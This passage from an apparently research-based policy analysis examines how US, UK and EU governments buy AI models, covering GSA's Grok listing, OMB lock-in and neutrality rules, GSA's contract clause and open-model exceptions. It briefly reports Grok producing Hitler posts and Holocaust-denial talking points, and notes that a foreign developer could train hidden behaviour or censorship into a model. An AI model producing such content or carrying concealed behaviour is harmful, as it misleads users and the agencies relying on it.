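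The clearest documentary evidence concerns GSA, which WIRED reported in August 2025 had dropped xAI from its planned AI offers after Grok's Hitler posts. WIRED then obtained an internal email in which a senior GSA official told staff to restore Grok to the purchasing catalogue as soon as possible, on the White House's instructions. GSA announced its 42-cent Grok deal in September 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and more than 30 other organisations asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the administration's own demand for accurate and neutral AI.

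If the email is genuine, someone at the White House intervened to get Grok listed. That would be more direct evidence of political influence than the statistical studies of connected firms provide, because their evidence is inferred from patterns of awards. But the email does not show why the White House intervened. It may have been a favour to Musk, or officials may have wanted every leading American developer in the programme. GSA had just made similar deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and leaving out a major competitor would also have looked political.

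The Pentagon award came after Trump and Musk had quarrelled publicly in June, when Musk was out of favour. This makes it less likely that the award was simply a reward to Musk, although officials who had worked with him were still in government. A wish to try several vendors explains the Pentagon award about as well as favouritism does. It explains the GSA email less well, because the agency had reportedly already decided against Grok.

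Agencies could ignore the offer, and a catalogue listing does not make a model the default. Favouritism would do more harm if officials told staff to use Grok instead of models that did better in tests. Records of the tests that GSA and the Pentagon ran before choosing xAI would help show whether the choice was based on merit.

### Britain's agreements outside competition

The British government has dealt with AI companies through memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do together but are not legally binding. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and others with Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later that year. The OpenAI memorandum mentions possible uses of AI in justice, defence and education. No company had to compete for a memorandum, because the government was not formally buying anything.

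Ministers presented the agreements as a way to attract investment and improve public services. Critics, including the campaign group Foxglove, objected that the OpenAI agreement was vague and brought a powerful company closer to government and its data. Regular meetings with officials could also help a company learn what a department will want to buy, or persuade the department to describe its needs to suit the company's product. The company would then start a later competition with an advantage, even if the formal process was fair.

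In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic had been the first of these companies to sign a memorandum, but that does not prove the memorandum led to its selection. Officials may have chosen Claude because it suited the task, and companies with capable models are likely to attract both memoranda and contracts.

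The memoranda do not exclude other suppliers, and the government signed them with several competing companies, so an innocent explanation fits at least as well as capture. Evidence of capture might include a procurement requirement that officials drafted with one of these companies before its rivals saw it, or a series of contracts that companies without a memorandum lost despite better bids. If companies without a memorandum regularly won contracts, the memoranda would look more like publicity than a way to favour the companies that signed them.

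## Rules and contract terms meant to keep the choice open

Britain's memoranda of understanding are not binding. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) and GSA have written rules that agencies must follow when buying AI. Some of these rules are meant to keep vendors replaceable, but others let officials judge what a model tells its users, which could narrow the choice of models.

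### OMB's terms against lock-in

The Biden and Trump administrations have both told agencies not to depend on one AI vendor. Young (2024), President Biden's budget director, gave that instruction in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Vought (2025), President Trump's budget director, replaced her memorandum with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* but kept the aim. He warns against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" and requires AI contracts to include terms that reduce the risk.

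Some of the terms concern data rights, which determine who may use what an agency puts into a system and what comes out. A vendor may never train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. This prevents vendors from using that data to gain an advantage over their rivals, as Chinese facial-recognition companies did with police video. An agency can also claim rights to the code and models that a vendor produces for it. Those rights are worth less when the model is closed, because an agency that owns a fine-tuned version still needs the vendor's underlying weights to run it.

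Portability means an agency can take its data and models to another vendor without paying for a burdensome conversion. Interoperability means products from different vendors can exchange information and work together, usually through open data formats and documented programming interfaces. An agency with both can replace a model without changing most of the surrounding system.

Vought suggests favouring vendors who publish uniform prices and avoid minimum spends, bulk deals and exclusive discounts that push a customer to buy everything from one company. The first OneGov offers fitted this advice badly, since agencies paid almost nothing for a year without knowing what they would pay afterwards. In September, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported OpenAI's move to usage-based pricing, which fits the advice better.

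The memorandum requires contracts to address lock-in, but Vought gives only examples of how, which leaves a lot to each agency. A vague promise to share knowledge at the end of the contract might be enough. He also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The last exemption could be large, because vendors often bring AI into government by adding it to software that agencies already use.

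The terms cover contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date. By then, GSA had announced its first one-dollar offers. A year later, the health department (HHS) still wanted a sole-source award to keep Claude running.

Vought's rules on testing may help more. Contracts must let agencies evaluate a system regularly. An agency that does this independently must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see, and it can also run the same test on a rival's model.

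### What "unbiased" means and who checks it

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

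The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives reliability as the government's reason. It says Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that built-in ideology can distort its output. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive examples. The general concern has some basis, because audits have found that models from different developers lean the same way politically, and experiments have found that a slanted model can shift its users' opinions.

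*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions that December. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask about hidden instructions, content filters, tests for political bias, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

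Each agency therefore decides for itself whether a model is unbiased, largely from documents the vendor wrote, and OMB sets no test that models must pass. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. She also notes that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. OMB says agencies should add the terms before extending a contract, but only where practicable, so the gap may last. Vought's April memorandum is firmer on testing, requiring new and renewed contracts to let agencies run their own evaluations.

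Her example of Grok is harder to answer. She and other campaigners told OMB that the model had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust deniers' talking points, yet agencies kept expanding its use. Hickok writes that, as of March 2026, the administration had not acted on its promise of harsh consequences for vendors of inaccurate models.

Critics think officials could favour models by viewpoint through selective enforcement. If every model leans a little and no one has set a limit, an official could find almost any vendor in breach, then pursue a company the administration dislikes and ignore a friendlier one. The treatment of Grok is consistent with that, but also with an administration that was not enforcing the rule against anyone. Officials could largely settle the matter by running the same test on every vendor's model and publishing the results.

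### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA has tried to turn these policies into a standard clause for the contracts it manages. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first draft to January 2026. GSA published longer versions in March and June and released the final text at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October as a "deviation", which GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking.

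| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must favour models under US control, but may use incidental foreign components | Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas" such as DEI | Unbiased AI principles remain | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
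| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Who else must comply | Every company that provides the AI | Companies in certain roles, such as developer | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA proposed this within days of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over similar wording. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence in the June version.

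The March draft's portability term required vendors to let agencies export everything, including conversation histories and collections of reference documents, in a form complete enough to rebuild in another system. This would remove much of the work of moving records, but an agency's prompts might still work less well on a different model.

According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause also requires vendors to delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, when a contract ends. Deletion protects secrets, but an agency that wants to reuse any of this work must get a copy first.

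GSA cut back the neutrality terms most. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised HHS's award, welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The software industry group BSA had also called the principles infeasible.

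Officials still have considerable discretion. They may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and suspend it at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears officials could use the phrase as a pretext for refusing to work with vendors whose content they call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though he sees less room for "political weaponization" than in the earlier drafts.

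Under the March draft, GSA could also keep its test questions secret. This makes sense because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to pass, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether officials held every vendor to the same standard. GSA could publish the questions once it had replaced them, along with every vendor's scores.

### The objection about open models

The March ban on foreign AI would have excluded Switzerland's Apertus and perhaps many American products. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, pointed out that US companies use open-source components from international communities and employ developers abroad. In June GSA replaced the ban with a preference for US-controlled models and allowed incidental foreign components that introduce no security risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

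The June draft created a different obstacle through its "flow-down" terms, which a contractor must pass on to the companies behind its product. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that such publishers could not meet the terms, so the clause would shut their models out. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, objected to being responsible for systems it does not control. Both companies had a commercial interest, but the problem was real and would have applied to OLMo, whose American developer, Ai2, has federal research funding. The clause would have made it hard for agencies to buy models that the government was funding.

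The final clause largely solves this by applying the flow-down terms only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees the data.

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor need not pass the foreign-control terms down to a "fully open model", which GSA defines as one whose weights, code, and training, validation and test data are all open to public inspection. Models with only open weights do not qualify for this exception.

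Apertus and OLMo come close to GSA's definition. The German–English model Soofi S probably doesn't meet it, because part of its training data is under a commercial licence. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude does not meet it yet, because some of the data is still to come. A model from a subsidised South Korean or Indian company would not qualify if the company kept the training data private. Much of what foreign governments have funded therefore falls outside the exception.

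GSA has a reason to be stricter with these models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA asked at its July listening session whether the clause adequately addressed foreign owners who might covertly change a model and so affect government decisions. A developer can train censorship or other hidden behaviour into a model before an agency downloads the weights, but cannot change the downloaded copy afterwards. Training data would help outsiders look for such behaviour, though testing the finished model may reveal more.

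Agencies need not apply OMB's neutrality rules to a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though they should still check it before use. If an agency builds its own language model, Vought expects it to document how it trained and tested the model, much as a vendor would.

### Practical ways to keep a choice

A shared platform gives staff several companies' models in one place, so staff can compare the models and switch between them without a new contract. GSA launched USAi for this purpose in August 2025. It was free to agencies at first, but GSA now charges for it. In March 2026 Hickok listed USAi's suppliers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

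GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day the president banned Anthropic's products, and agencies could turn to the platform's other suppliers. The platform made it easier to cope with losing a vendor, but it also made the ban easier to carry out, because one office could remove the model for every agency at once.

Awarding contracts to several vendors is meant to keep any one of them from dictating the price at renewal. The Pentagon did this with four companies in 2025. But a second contract protects an agency only if it could move its work to the second vendor. HHS gave its staff both ChatGPT and Claude, then argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

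If an agency builds its own chatbot and connects it to a vendor's model through a programming interface, engineers can replace the model without changing the screen that staff use. The Food and Drug Administration relied on this kind of arrangement when it began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. An agency that switches still has to check the new model's answers and adjust its prompts. It also needs to avoid tools that only one vendor offers, or the new model will not work with the chatbot.

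Before signing a renewal, an agency could use an exit test to find out how hard it would be to leave its vendor. Staff would run real tasks on a rival's model and record the errors and the hours of work. If the results were good, the agency could credibly threaten to leave, and if they were bad, it would know to start preparing. GSA's clause provides for a more limited trial, in which vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to let agencies try a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. But the new model normally comes from the same vendor, so the trial does not show whether the agency could leave.

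Thirty days may also be short. An agency with 20 important prompts to recheck could need about 333 hours, or two people working full time for the whole month. Finishing within a 15-day trial would take four people. Zava adds that a contractor reselling another company's model must tell the agency within five business days of learning that the model will be retired, but the contractor does not control the retirement date. Commercial notice can be longer, as in September 2026, when Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet. Agencies could write a longer overlap into their contracts. Giving agencies the right to test other vendors' models on their own exported data also places little burden on a vendor.

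All these remedies require people who can build tests and judge the results. Federal auditors found that agencies had trouble getting such experts, and GSA closed 18F, its own team of software specialists, in March 2025. An agency with in-house experts would still have to pay to switch, but it would not have to rely on vendors to tell it how hard switching would be. In-house expertise may be the remedy to fund first, because the others achieve little without it.

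### Buying American or European

Vought tells agencies to follow US policy by maximising their use of AI products developed and produced in the United States, wherever the law allows. A domestic supplier is less exposed to a foreign government's orders, and buying from one supports local jobs and skills. But the preference does not make an agency less dependent on any particular American company, and it did not protect agencies in February 2026, when the US president cut off an American vendor.

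The European Union has more reason to worry about foreign suppliers, because most of the leading models come from the United States or China. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 encourages, but does not legally require, public bodies to buy European AI, with a focus on open-source products. The EU and the United States are both parties to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which limits how far either can exclude the other's bidders.

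A preference for European models works like insurance against suddenly losing access to American ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a European model costs $300 per employee a year and an equally good American one costs $240. An agency with 10,000 employees would pay an extra $600,000 a year for the European model. If suddenly losing the American model would cost the agency $6 million, the premium is worth paying only if the chance of that happening is above 10% a year. The premium would be higher if the European model were weaker. A preference also reduces the number of bidders, which makes it easier for the remaining ones to charge more at renewal.

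Buying from a local company is also incomplete insurance, because that company may itself depend on foreign suppliers. A European company may train its models on American chips and run them in an American company's cloud. Even Apertus relied on Nvidia's chips and on models from Alibaba and Meta. Buying locally then moves the dependence further down the supply chain, where it may be less urgent. A company that hosts a model can cut off access the same day, but machines already running keep working if a chip supplier refuses new orders.

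A preference for open weights seems to reduce dependence more directly than a preference based on the developer's nationality, because an agency can move an open-weight model from one host to another, or run it itself, whoever made it. The agency gives up some performance if the best models are closed, and it still needs chips and skilled staff.

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to help customers leave and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. These rules cover both European and foreign providers. They should make it cheaper to move data and applications out of a cloud service that hosts AI.
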